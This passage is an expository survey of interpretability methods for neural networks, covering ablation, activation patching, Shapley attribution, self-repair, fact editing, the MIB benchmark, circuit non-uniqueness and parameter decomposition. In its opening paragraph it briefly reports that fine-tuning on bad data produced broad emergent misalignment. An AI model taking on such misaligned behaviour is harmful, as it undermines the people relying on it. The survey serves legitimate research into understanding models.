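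*Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) states that merged models should ideally match models fine-tuned on single tasks, but that existing ways of combining task vectors fell short of this. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) tries to make task vectors combine better by changing only some of the weights. Its test for subtracting a task is how low accuracy on that task can go while the model keeps at least 95 percent of its performance on a control task. This test could easily miss an effect as remote as emergent misalignment. Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than adding separately trained changes could explain.

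### Whether a fine-tuning fix is a kludge

Some fine-tuning resembles the kludges in scientific simulations. Counting *a* and adding one is a poor way to count *b*, and it works only because the data happen to contain one more *b* than *a*. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar practice, in which developers train a second model to correct the output of a first, then a third to correct the second. Eventually, improving any one model can make the whole system worse, because the later models have learned to correct the old errors.

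The comparison fails when fine-tuning strengthens a mechanism that already works, as arithmetic training apparently did for the heads that track objects in boxes. It is also hard to apply to a network's weights because most of them, unlike the chemical engineers' code, have no specification that a change could violate.

A developer who has kept the base weights can undo fine-tuning exactly by subtracting the whole task vector. This is often easier than removing a kludge once other code depends on it, but it also removes everything useful the model learned from fine-tuning. To keep the useful part, the developer would have to know which part of the change in weights caused which behaviour.

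## Attributing behaviour by removing or replacing components

Researchers often ablate one component to find out which part of a network produces a behaviour, but the result depends on what replaces the component and on which other components are working.

Much of this research uses a small task called *indirect object identification*. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". A language model gives every possible next token a score, its *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Researchers usually measure the margin

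m = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, to a circuit of 26 heads. Three of these, the *name movers*, copy the correct name to the output.

### What to put in the component's place

Suppose a component's normal activity on some input is a. An experimenter replaces it with a value v, lets the rest of the network run, and calculates

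effect = m(a) − m(v)

The common kinds of ablation differ in their choice of v:

- *Zero ablation* sets v to 0 and tests how the network does without the component's output.
- *Mean ablation* uses the component's average activity over a dataset. This keeps whatever the component contributes on every input and removes only the variation.
- *Resampling ablation* uses the component's activity on another input, chosen at random. It tests whether the component's information about this particular input matters.

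These choices can differ greatly in strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on one scale, using pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. If c is the midpoint between a component's activity on the two statements and h is half the difference, the dose is

λ = (v − c) / h

Suppose the activity is 10 on the true statement and 8 on the false one, so c is 9 and h is 1. On the true statement, the normal activity has a dose of +1, and swapping in the activity from the false statement gives −1. Zero ablation gives −9, far outside the range from −1 to +1. If the dataset average is 9.5, mean ablation gives 0.5. But for another pair, with activities of 9.1 and 8.9, the same average gives a dose of 5. With zero or mean ablation, the dose therefore varies between examples, and the experimenter doesn't control it.

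### Copying activity from another input

*Activation patching* takes the replacement from a second input chosen for comparison. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activity at one layer and position with the activity from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activity was enough to cause the shift. If the output stays the same, the activity may still carry relevant information that only has an effect in combination with a second component, whose activity still comes from the Colosseum prompt.

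Researchers patch in two directions. In *noising*, they run the clean input, on which the behaviour occurs, and insert a component's activity from a corrupted input, on which it does not. In *denoising*, they run the corrupted input and insert the activity from the clean one:

noising effect = m(clean) − m(clean, component from corrupted run)

denoising effect = m(corrupted, component from clean run) − m(corrupted)

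Noising tests whether the behaviour degrades when one component loses its information, while denoising tests whether restoring that information is enough to recover the behaviour.

### When either part suffices and when both are needed

The two directions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a behaviour Y, which is 1 when fully present and 0 when absent, depends on two components, A and B. The table shows three ways they might combine.

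| | Either suffices | Effects add up | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y with neither component | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y with only one of them | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Y with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring A alone | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction of A and B | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, is an average over contexts. One starts with no components working, adds them in random order, and averages the gain from adding A. With two components, A comes first half the time, so

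Shapley value of A = ½ [Y(A) − Y(neither)] + ½ [Y(A and B) − Y(B)]

If either component suffices, A adds 1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. If both are needed, A adds 1 only when it comes second. The average is ½ in both cases. An exact calculation needs the output for every possible subset of components. The heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so researchers estimate the average from a sample of orders.

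The *interaction* is the amount by which the joint effect of two components differs from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = Y(A and B) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(neither)

Some researchers count losses from removal instead of gains from restoration, which reverses the sign.

Shapley values always add up to the total change in behaviour, but one number per component cannot show how the components work together. The values are the same in the first and last columns, even though a developer who wants to eliminate the behaviour has to remove both components in the first and only one in the last.

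Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use both directions of patching to distinguish the three arrangements, which they call OR, ADDER and AND gates. Noising alone finds all the parts of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising alone finds all the parts of OR and ADDER gates. A connection that matters only under noising therefore belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters under both belongs to an ADDER gate. This sorting works only if the researcher sets comparable thresholds for the two experiments.

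Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates, where either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour. A program that removes components one at a time, and restores any whose removal does damage, removes whichever of the two it tests first and keeps the other. A method that scores both components in the intact network gives each a score of zero and drops both.

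### Whether shares of responsibility exist

Biologists met this problem long before neural networks, when they tried to divide the causes of a trait between genes and environment. In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), Richard Lewontin explained that if two people build a wall by each laying bricks, one can measure their contributions by counting the bricks, but not if one person mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks. Elliott Sober argued similarly in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988) that one can divide an effect among its causes when their effects add up, but not when they interact.

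The Shapley value does not refute this argument. It divides the total according to a reasonable rule, but the equal shares in the first and last columns come from that rule, and nothing about component A corresponds to its half.

The usual reply is that narrower questions still have definite answers, such as how much difference A makes, compared with a stated alternative, while B is working. For the three columns, the answers are 0, ½ and 1 while B is working, and 1, ½ and 0 while it is not. Both sets of answers are facts about the system rather than products of an averaging rule. So a claim about what happens when one replaces a head's activity in a stated way, with everything else intact, can be true or false, but a claim that the head "contributes 20 percent" of a behaviour is incomplete.

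### How much components interact in real models

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the noising effect of a component equals its denoising effect plus the interaction between that component and the activity that bypasses it. In a transformer, some activity always bypasses a component, because the residual stream carries earlier layers' output around it. Researchers can measure the interaction by patching in both directions and subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect. In the table, this gives 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = +1.

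The size of the interaction depends partly on the inputs. Suppose that switching from the corrupted to the clean input changes the component's output by δ_M and the bypassing activity by δ_B. Then

interaction = δ_M · H · δ_B

where H contains averaged second derivatives of the behaviour, like the Hessian that described the coupling of parameters in training, but now taken with respect to activity. If later layers just add the two signals, H is zero and so is the interaction. If they multiply the signals, and the signals rise from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 3, the interaction is 6.

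Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads in several models by noising effect and, separately, by denoising effect. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task in which the clean and corrupted prompts differed by one word. On indirect object identification, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when the corrupted prompt was less similar to the clean one. With the less similar prompt, the correlation fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Researchers studying the same task can therefore reach very different conclusions about which heads matter, depending on the direction of patching and the choice of corrupted prompt.

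Each ranking underrates some heads, so neither is the right one. Noising gives low scores to *backup* heads, which take over when the name movers fail. Denoising gives scores near zero to heads that detect a repeated name, because their signal has an effect only if other heads are active. In GPT-2 small, replacing the activity of all 144 heads lowered the margin less than replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit, so the damage does not always grow with the number of heads replaced.

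Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers whose correct circuits were known in advance, because a compiler had built them from written programs rather than by training. In 99 of them, the interaction between components was practically zero everywhere. A method that assumes components have separate effects can therefore do well on such networks and still fail on trained ones.

### Gradients, masks and regression

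Exact patching requires a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* instead estimates all the effects at once from the slopes of the margin:

estimated effect = (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a

where a is the component's activity on the clean input and a′ its activity on the corrupted one. This answers a different question, namely how much the output would change if its present slope continued all the way to a′. The estimate is exact if the output is a straight-line function of the activity, and can be badly wrong otherwise.

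For example, a + b − ab equals 1 if either input is 1, so it represents the either-or case. With both inputs at 1, its slope for a is 1 − b = 0, and attribution patching gives A no credit. The product ab represents the case where both are needed. Its slope for a is b = 1, so A and B each get a score of 1, although there is only 1 to explain. *Integrated gradients* averages the slope along a straight line from the corrupted values to the clean ones:

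score = (a − a′) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂a dα

where α goes from 0 at the corrupted end to 1 at the clean end. The average slope from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is ½ in both examples. The scores now add up correctly, but they no longer distinguish the two cases, just like the Shapley values.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, divide the same quantity more finely, among all the paths that run from an input through one neuron in each layer to the output. For each path, they multiply the slopes along it and average the product over α. The contributions of all the paths add up exactly to the change in the output. A network with 12 layers of 128 neurons has about 10²⁸ paths, so they use a search that discards any group of paths shown to contain none of the strongest.

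Scoring each onward path from a neuron separately can reveal cancellation that the neuron's total score hides. In a network trained on handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found a neuron that was very active on images of a 3 but added little to the network's score for "3". The positive and negative effects along its 16,384 onward paths were about as strong as in cases where the neuron had a large overall effect, but they nearly cancelled. Each path still gets only a single score, however, so interactions between paths need separate tests.

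A *learned mask*, like those that Béna and Goodman applied to weights, picks out a small set of parts that is enough for a task. For components, it gives each one a number α between 0 and 1 and replaces its activity with a mixture:

α · (clean activity) + (1 − α) · (corrupted activity)

Training adjusts the α values to preserve the behaviour while keeping few components clean. In the either-or case, keeping just A or just B clean is enough, so the trained mask may keep either one.

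Ordinary masks need a separate training run for each desired number of components. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn one ranking for all sizes, naming the method after Russian nesting dolls. At each training step, the program draws a random budget k, and each component i with score sᵢ gets

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c)

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the program chooses c so that the α values add up to k. With three components whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Training then raises the scores of components that help preserve the behaviour across many budgets.

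Shah, Ilyas and Madry, in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), use regression. They ablate many random sets of components, record the output each time, and fit the formula

output ≈ w₀ + w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …

where kᵢ is 1 if component i is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The weight wᵢ estimates how much component i matters on average while a random selection of the others is missing. One can test the formula by predicting the results of new ablations, which is a stricter check than a plausible ranking.

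The weights also depend on how many components the experimenter ablates at a time. In the two-component examples, if each component is ablated half the time, A gets a weight of 0.5 in the either-or case and in the both-needed case. If each is ablated only a tenth of the time, B is usually present, so A gets 0.1 in the either-or case and 0.9 in the both-needed case.

### Self-repair

In *self-repair*, later components change their output after an ablation and restore part of the lost behaviour. When Kevin Wang and colleagues removed the name movers in GPT-2 small, other heads made up for much of the lost effect. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between layers in a language model with seven billion parameters. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda attributed some of it to normalization, a step that rescales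 the residual stream, and some to neurons that normally counteract an earlier head. They concluded that the process was noisy and probably had no single mechanism.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much of a component's contribution self-repair can hide. Removing the three name movers changed the margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. An experimenter who removed one component at a time would have underestimated the contribution of both groups.

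To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and looked for the largest increase. Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method's figure fell to 40 percent, so it was not just detecting heads that react to any disturbance. The method requires knowing which components to remove first.

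Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair into parts. Some heads, called *copy-suppression heads*, normally reduce the score of the name the model is about to choose. If the name movers send a weaker signal, these heads subtract less. The accounting is

loss at output = removed contribution − released suppression − backup response − change in normalization

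In GPT-2 XL, the researchers removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the name. The rest of the network compensated for 0.97 logits of the lost contribution. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other components, and about 0.14 from normalization.

Gupta and colleagues then compared Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same text. They removed enough attention heads from each to cut 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the whole loss and ended slightly above its original margin, while the 12-billion-parameter model remained about 0.38 logits below its own. The main reason is that the small model normally suppresses its answer by about 1.1 logits and the large one by only 0.2, so the large model has less suppression to release. Its other attention heads also compensated less.

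How much self-repair hides a component's contribution therefore varies between models, so a fixed factor cannot correct for it. Nor does the fact that a smaller model keeps working after damage mean that a larger one in the same family will. These measurements cover a single task and models far smaller than today's leading ones, so they do not show how much repair to expect in the leading models.

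Ahmad and colleagues doubt that "repair" is the right description. They tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters on judging statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect. They varied the dose λ of these core neurons and measured how much each of a set of later neurons and directions supported the correct verdict. Over the normal range, the support was close to a straight line:

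support = own + γλ

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. In the intact model, λ is 1 and the later neuron's support is −1, which counts against the correct verdict. If an ablation sets λ to 0, the neuron's support becomes +0.5. The neuron follows the same rule in both cases, but someone who saw only these two values might conclude that it had changed its behaviour to compensate for the ablation.

Of the 81 later directions that the core neurons could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well. The researchers chose the directions because they were connected with words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold for other components. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all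 with negative slopes.

This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' account of dormant backups. If own is 1.5 and γ is −1.5, a component has no effect in the intact model and an effect of 1.5 after the ablation. It looks dormant because two influences cancel, and it needs no mechanism for detecting damage. Both accounts treat the either-or interaction as real, but Ahmad and colleagues dispute that the network responds to damage.

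### Locating a fact and editing it

If researchers have correctly located a behaviour in a component, one might expect changing that component to be the best way to change the behaviour. The main test of this idea concerns facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used *causal tracing*, a form of denoising. They disturbed the words that name a subject, such as a famous building, then restored the model's normal activity at one place at a time. Restoring certain middle layers brought back the right answer most strongly, and the researchers could change a fact by editing the weights of such a layer.

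Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing and editing results for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Editing success depended strongly on which layer they edited, but the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer would work best for a particular fact. The researchers could often change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had found little. The connection remained weak at best when they redefined the editing task in several ways to make it more like tracing.

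The tracing results may still be correct, because tracing tests whether a layer's activity is enough to restore an answer, while editing tests whether new weights can override it. A change at any of many points in a chain of layers can alter the final answer, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

Later work has supported both sides. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch found that well-chosen edits to random attention heads could improve a model's truthfulness about as much as edits to heads that researchers had singled out. But in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues reported that edits were more robust when they targeted the components that look up a fact than when they targeted the components that tracing methods ranked highest by their effect on the output. So knowing the mechanism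 can help with editing, but a high tracing score does not replace that knowledge.

A researcher can also search directly for an edit that changes the behaviour. Arora and colleagues applied their masks to the weight changes from fine-tuning and found that resetting about one percent of a model's weights could reverse one trained behaviour while mostly preserving the model's general abilities. Their search scored each set of weights by the effect of resetting it, so its success does not show that an independent method of locating the behaviour would have picked the same weights.

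### Benchmark scores and what they reward

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare these methods on the same models and tasks. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. A method ranks the model's connections, and the benchmark keeps between 0.1 and 100 percent of them while replacing the rest with activity from a corrupted input. *Faithfulness* is then

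f = (m of circuit − m with everything replaced) / (m of full model − m with everything replaced)

If the full model has a margin of 3, replacing everything gives −3, and a circuit reaches 1.5, then f is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

The benchmark has two main scores. *CMD* is the average distance between f and 1 over all circuit sizes, so 0 is best. *CPR* is the average of f itself, and higher is better. A method whose circuits match the model at every size would have a CMD of 0 and a CPR of 1. If f were 1.5 at every size, CMD would worsen to 0.5 while CPR would improve to 1.5.

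The table gives some of the CMD scores from the benchmark's launch.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

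The gradient methods scored close to perfect on the names and arithmetic tasks, but not on the hard science questions. Selecting whole components did poorly, partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections. The choice of replacement also mattered. On the names task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching scored 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.03 with corrupted inputs. The benchmark favours corrupted inputs because its own test uses them.

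Exact patching did not always score best. On names, where lower scores are better, it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5, where the best gradient method scored 0.01. Limited compute meant that Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching, which may have worsened its scores. They also point out that it measures each connection separately, and removing many together may have a different effect. Even perfect measurements of individual effects may therefore not identify the best set of connections.

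*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports modest improvements from a competition later that year. One team averaged the rankings from several methods and raised the CPR for names in GPT-2 small from 2.30, the score for exact patching, to 2.43. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, and got some of the best CMD scores.

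Arora and colleagues report a much larger gain for Matryoshka attribution, with an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. But an average far above 1 means the circuits' outputs favour the correct answer much more strongly than the full model's do. A method can achieve this by leaving out components that suppress the correct answer, such as copy-suppression heads. The resulting circuits help identify which components support a behaviour, but they do not describe how the full model produces it.

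Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25 from the step between half of the components and all of them. They propose a second score, compactness, which measures how often circuits choose the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On compactness, their standard method beat integrated gradients for some types of component and scored slightly below it for others.

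The benchmark also tests claims about what a component represents. For example, someone might claim that certain directions in a model's activity represent whether to carry a one when adding two numbers. Adding 17 and 25 requires a carry, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If the claim is right and an experimenter copies the activity along only those directions from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. A wrong prediction counts against the claim, even if the directions clearly affect the answer.

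Mueller and colleagues found that directions trained for this purpose did best overall, while directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. For the position of the right answer in easier science questions, the trained directions gave the predicted output up to 84 percent of the time in Llama 3.1. For the carried one in addition problems, they did so at most 65 percent of the time in Llama 3.1 and 35 percent in the smaller Gemma 2. The models may add in some other way, or the search may have missed the right directions.

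## Whether a network has one correct division into parts

Every method in the previous section ranks parts that a researcher has chosen to score, whether attention heads, connections, neurons or directions. If many different selections of parts pass the same tests, a statement such as "these 26 heads do the task" describes only one of them. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. By analogy, a description of a network's parts is *identifiable* if the evidence rules out every alternative.

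### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search through the possible explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs x and y is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One way is to calculate "x or y" and "x and y", and answer 1 when only the "or" is true. Another is to calculate "x but not y" and "y but not x", and answer 1 when either is true. An explanation has to state which steps the network takes and which neurons carry them out.

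In their first approach, Méloux and colleagues found circuits and then looked for the steps each one might carry out. They ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical operations that each neuron might perform. Suppose a neuron adds up the two inputs, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. If the cutoff between "off" and "on" is 0.5, it computes "x or y", but if the cutoff is 1.5, it computes "x and y". They accepted an interpretation of a circuit if the state of each neuron followed from the states of the neurons feeding it. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 acceptable interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

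They also worked in the other direction, from steps to neurons. They wrote two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons whose activity might represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match by copying activity between inputs, as in the example of the carried one in addition, and required every prediction to be right. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

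These counts include near-duplicates, since adding one harmless connection to a circuit makes a new circuit. But the two algorithms are competing explanations, and neither a perfect score on the standard test nor a preference for the simplest explanation was enough to choose between them.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, up to about four operations, perhaps because this left the network less spare capacity.

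Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, but researchers can look for counterexamples to the claim that only one is correct. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched only its last few layers, and found 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. Each of these, combined with the unchanged earlier layers, forms a working circuit for the whole network.

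### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different circuits that perform the same task, choosing between two names. Each circuit had to do the task with all the model's other connections set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits used 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of those in either circuit. Even without the penalty, the circuits found by 20 searches from different random starting points had only 20 connections in common.

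Chen and colleagues explain this by the number of possible combinations. The task only requires the right name to score higher than the wrong one. Suppose ten components each add 1 to the right name's margin, and a margin of 5 is enough. Any five components can then do the task, so there are 252 circuits of the smallest possible size, and some pairs share no components. The paper proves that different circuits with little overlap exist under certain assumptions, including that the components' contributions approximately add up.

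The paper concludes that no single connection is indispensable, but its results also suggest a small common core. The model chose the right name more than 90 percent of the time using only 11 connections that many of the circuits shared, and 86.7 percent of the time using only three of these. When the researchers excluded those three, their search found no circuit with more than 80 percent accuracy until they split the task into two sentence patterns and searched for a circuit for each. The three connections interact strongly, since cutting any one of them in the full model had almost no effect but cutting any two reduced accuracy to about 31 percent.

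A circuit that works alone may also not be what the model relies on when the whole model is running. Removing the first of the two large circuits reduced the model's accuracy to 46 percent, about chance, although more than nine tenths of the other circuit remained. Either the few shared connections were essential or the rest of the model interfered.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to treat every difference between circuits as a different mechanism. The models it studies had to copy a sequence. After seeing A B C D and, later, A B C, a model had to continue with D. The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in the training text and searched for circuits separately in each band and in a mixed control condition. Three runs per condition on each of five Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

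Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and that those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one frequency band also helped in the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The researchers call this mismatch "phantom specialization". To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that the two behaviours relied on different components, and the circuit search also found the difference.

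Their result also depends on keeping only the connections that the search selected. Many studies instead keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, and doing so raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Circuits that include so much of the model can all score well, which hides the differences between them.

### How much the researcher's choices matter

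Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much a description of a circuit depends on the search settings. He kept GPT-2 small and the task with two names fixed, and combined different ways of scoring connections, kinds of ablation, performance measures, size thresholds, prompts and random seeds, taking every setting from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 gave a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4 percent of their connections.

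The circuits differed even in the rough location they gave for the behaviour. About 48 percent lay mainly in the early layers and 44 percent mainly in the late layers. Some of this difference comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, 27 percent of pairs placed the behaviour in different parts of the model, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. The searches therefore found something real, but a researcher using other reasonable settings could still have reached a different conclusion. The choice of performance measure affected the location most, while the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, hardly affected it.

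Mahale disagrees with Bayat Makou and colleagues about what such differences mean. Mahale reports that his circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated and concludes that they were not versions of one mechanism. But he pooled results from many search methods, and a third of his circuits had only ten connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method and tested whether circuits worked on each other's inputs. Both findings could be right for the circuits they describe, and each covers only one or two simple tasks.

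Better procedures can make results more repeatable. A standard gradient method selects noticeably different connections when researchers draw a new sample from the same data. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a variant that is more stable and about equally faithful to the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a method for finding circuits in image classifiers. The circuits it found overlapped by more than 95 percent between any two of 40 runs, even for the least stable classes. But a repeatable result may not be the only correct one. In the example with ten equal components, a search that always picked components 1 to 5 would be perfectly stable, but components 6 to 10 would do the task equally well.

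### When one valid explanation is enough

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique, as long as they let people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute about searches for meaningful directions in a network's activity. Critics warned that changing the activity along such a direction may activate a normally dormant pathway, and so misrepresent how the network works. Defenders answered that the directions still let them predict and change the network's behaviour, which was their goal. Chen and colleagues similarly maintain that each circuit they found is meaningful, but only as one of many ways to do the task.

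Whether this reply works depends on how people want to use the explanation. In the example with ten components, a researcher who finds any circuit of five can correctly predict that the model can do the task with those five alone. But a developer who deletes those five to remove the behaviour will fail, because the remaining five can also do the task.

Researchers who want a unique explanation can impose stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out, but they doubt that this will always be enough. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe motion in terms of different quantities but make the same predictions, and explanations of neural networks may be underdetermined in the same way.

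### Letting the weights choose the parts

The language model studies above use the connections that programmers wrote into the architecture. *Parameter decomposition* instead writes a trained network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces, few of which are needed on any one input. An optimization program chooses the pieces, so they need not match neurons or heads. Two earlier versions, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, recovered known mechanisms from toy models, but nobody had applied them to a whole language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole small language model with a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition.

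The method begins by writing each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product uvᵀ is a *rank-one* piece. Given the input activity h, it returns u(v · h), so it responds only to the part of h that lies along v, and its output always lies along u. Rank-one LoRA corrections have the same form. A matrix may have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is the part of the matrix that the pieces leave out, and training keeps it small.

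Next, a second neural network reads the original model's internal activity and gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1, an estimate of how necessary that piece is at each position in a text. A penalty on these scores encourages the program to explain each prediction with as few pieces as possible. The importance network's stated dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the original model has.

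The program then tests the scores by weakening or removing pieces. It multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, m is always 1 and the piece stays. If g is 0, m can take any value from 0 to 1, so the program may remove the piece, keep it or weaken it. The model's predictions should stay nearly the same whatever values of r the program chooses for the different pieces.

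A further penalty discourages pieces that are needed very often. Without it, one piece could carry two unrelated computations that never occur together, because splitting it would not reduce the number of pieces needed at any position. The penalty for a piece needed n times is roughly proportional to n log₂(1 + n). This is about 666 for one piece needed 100 times and about 567 in total for two pieces needed 50 times each, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty.

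### Why pieces must be removable in any combination

The program needs to be able to remove the supposedly unimportant pieces in any combination, because removing them all together can miss pieces that cancel each other. In the earlier example of a zero group, two neurons have outgoing weights of +5 and −5. Removing both leaves the output the same, so a test that only removed all the unimportant pieces together would accept a score of 0 for each. If the program can also remove just one of them, the output changes, and both neurons have to count as important.

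The weaker test would even accept a decomposition unrelated to how the network works. Someone could invent a separate piece for each training example, chosen to give the right output on that example, and mark it as important only there. One more piece could make all the pieces add up to the original weights. With the unimportant pieces removed, the output would be right on every training example, but the pieces would only be a lookup table. Turning some of the other examples' pieces back on would generally ruin the output.

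The requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second input, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

No program can try every combination of values of r, so the stochastic predecessor tried random ones, which can miss the worst cases. Suppose 100 pairs of pieces contribute +5 and −5 each, so that every pair cancels. With random values, most of the errors cancel and the output typically changes by about 20. Keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones changes it by 500. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary, which uses gradients to search for the values of r that change the output most. The pieces and importance scores then have to improve until the values it finds no longer change the output much.

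Testing against an unlimited adversary would be too strict, however. In a network with superposition, inactive pieces add a little noise to every output. Suppose 1,000 of them each add or subtract 0.01, in equal numbers. Their effects cancel, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones raises the output by 5. The researchers make the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of texts to keep it from exploiting such accidents in single examples. They say they don't know exactly how much robustness a good decomposition needs.

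### What the method found in a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 internal weight matrices but not the table that translates between tokens and activity, which contains more than half of the parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use at the end of training. On average, 205 pieces had nonzero importance at any one position in a text.

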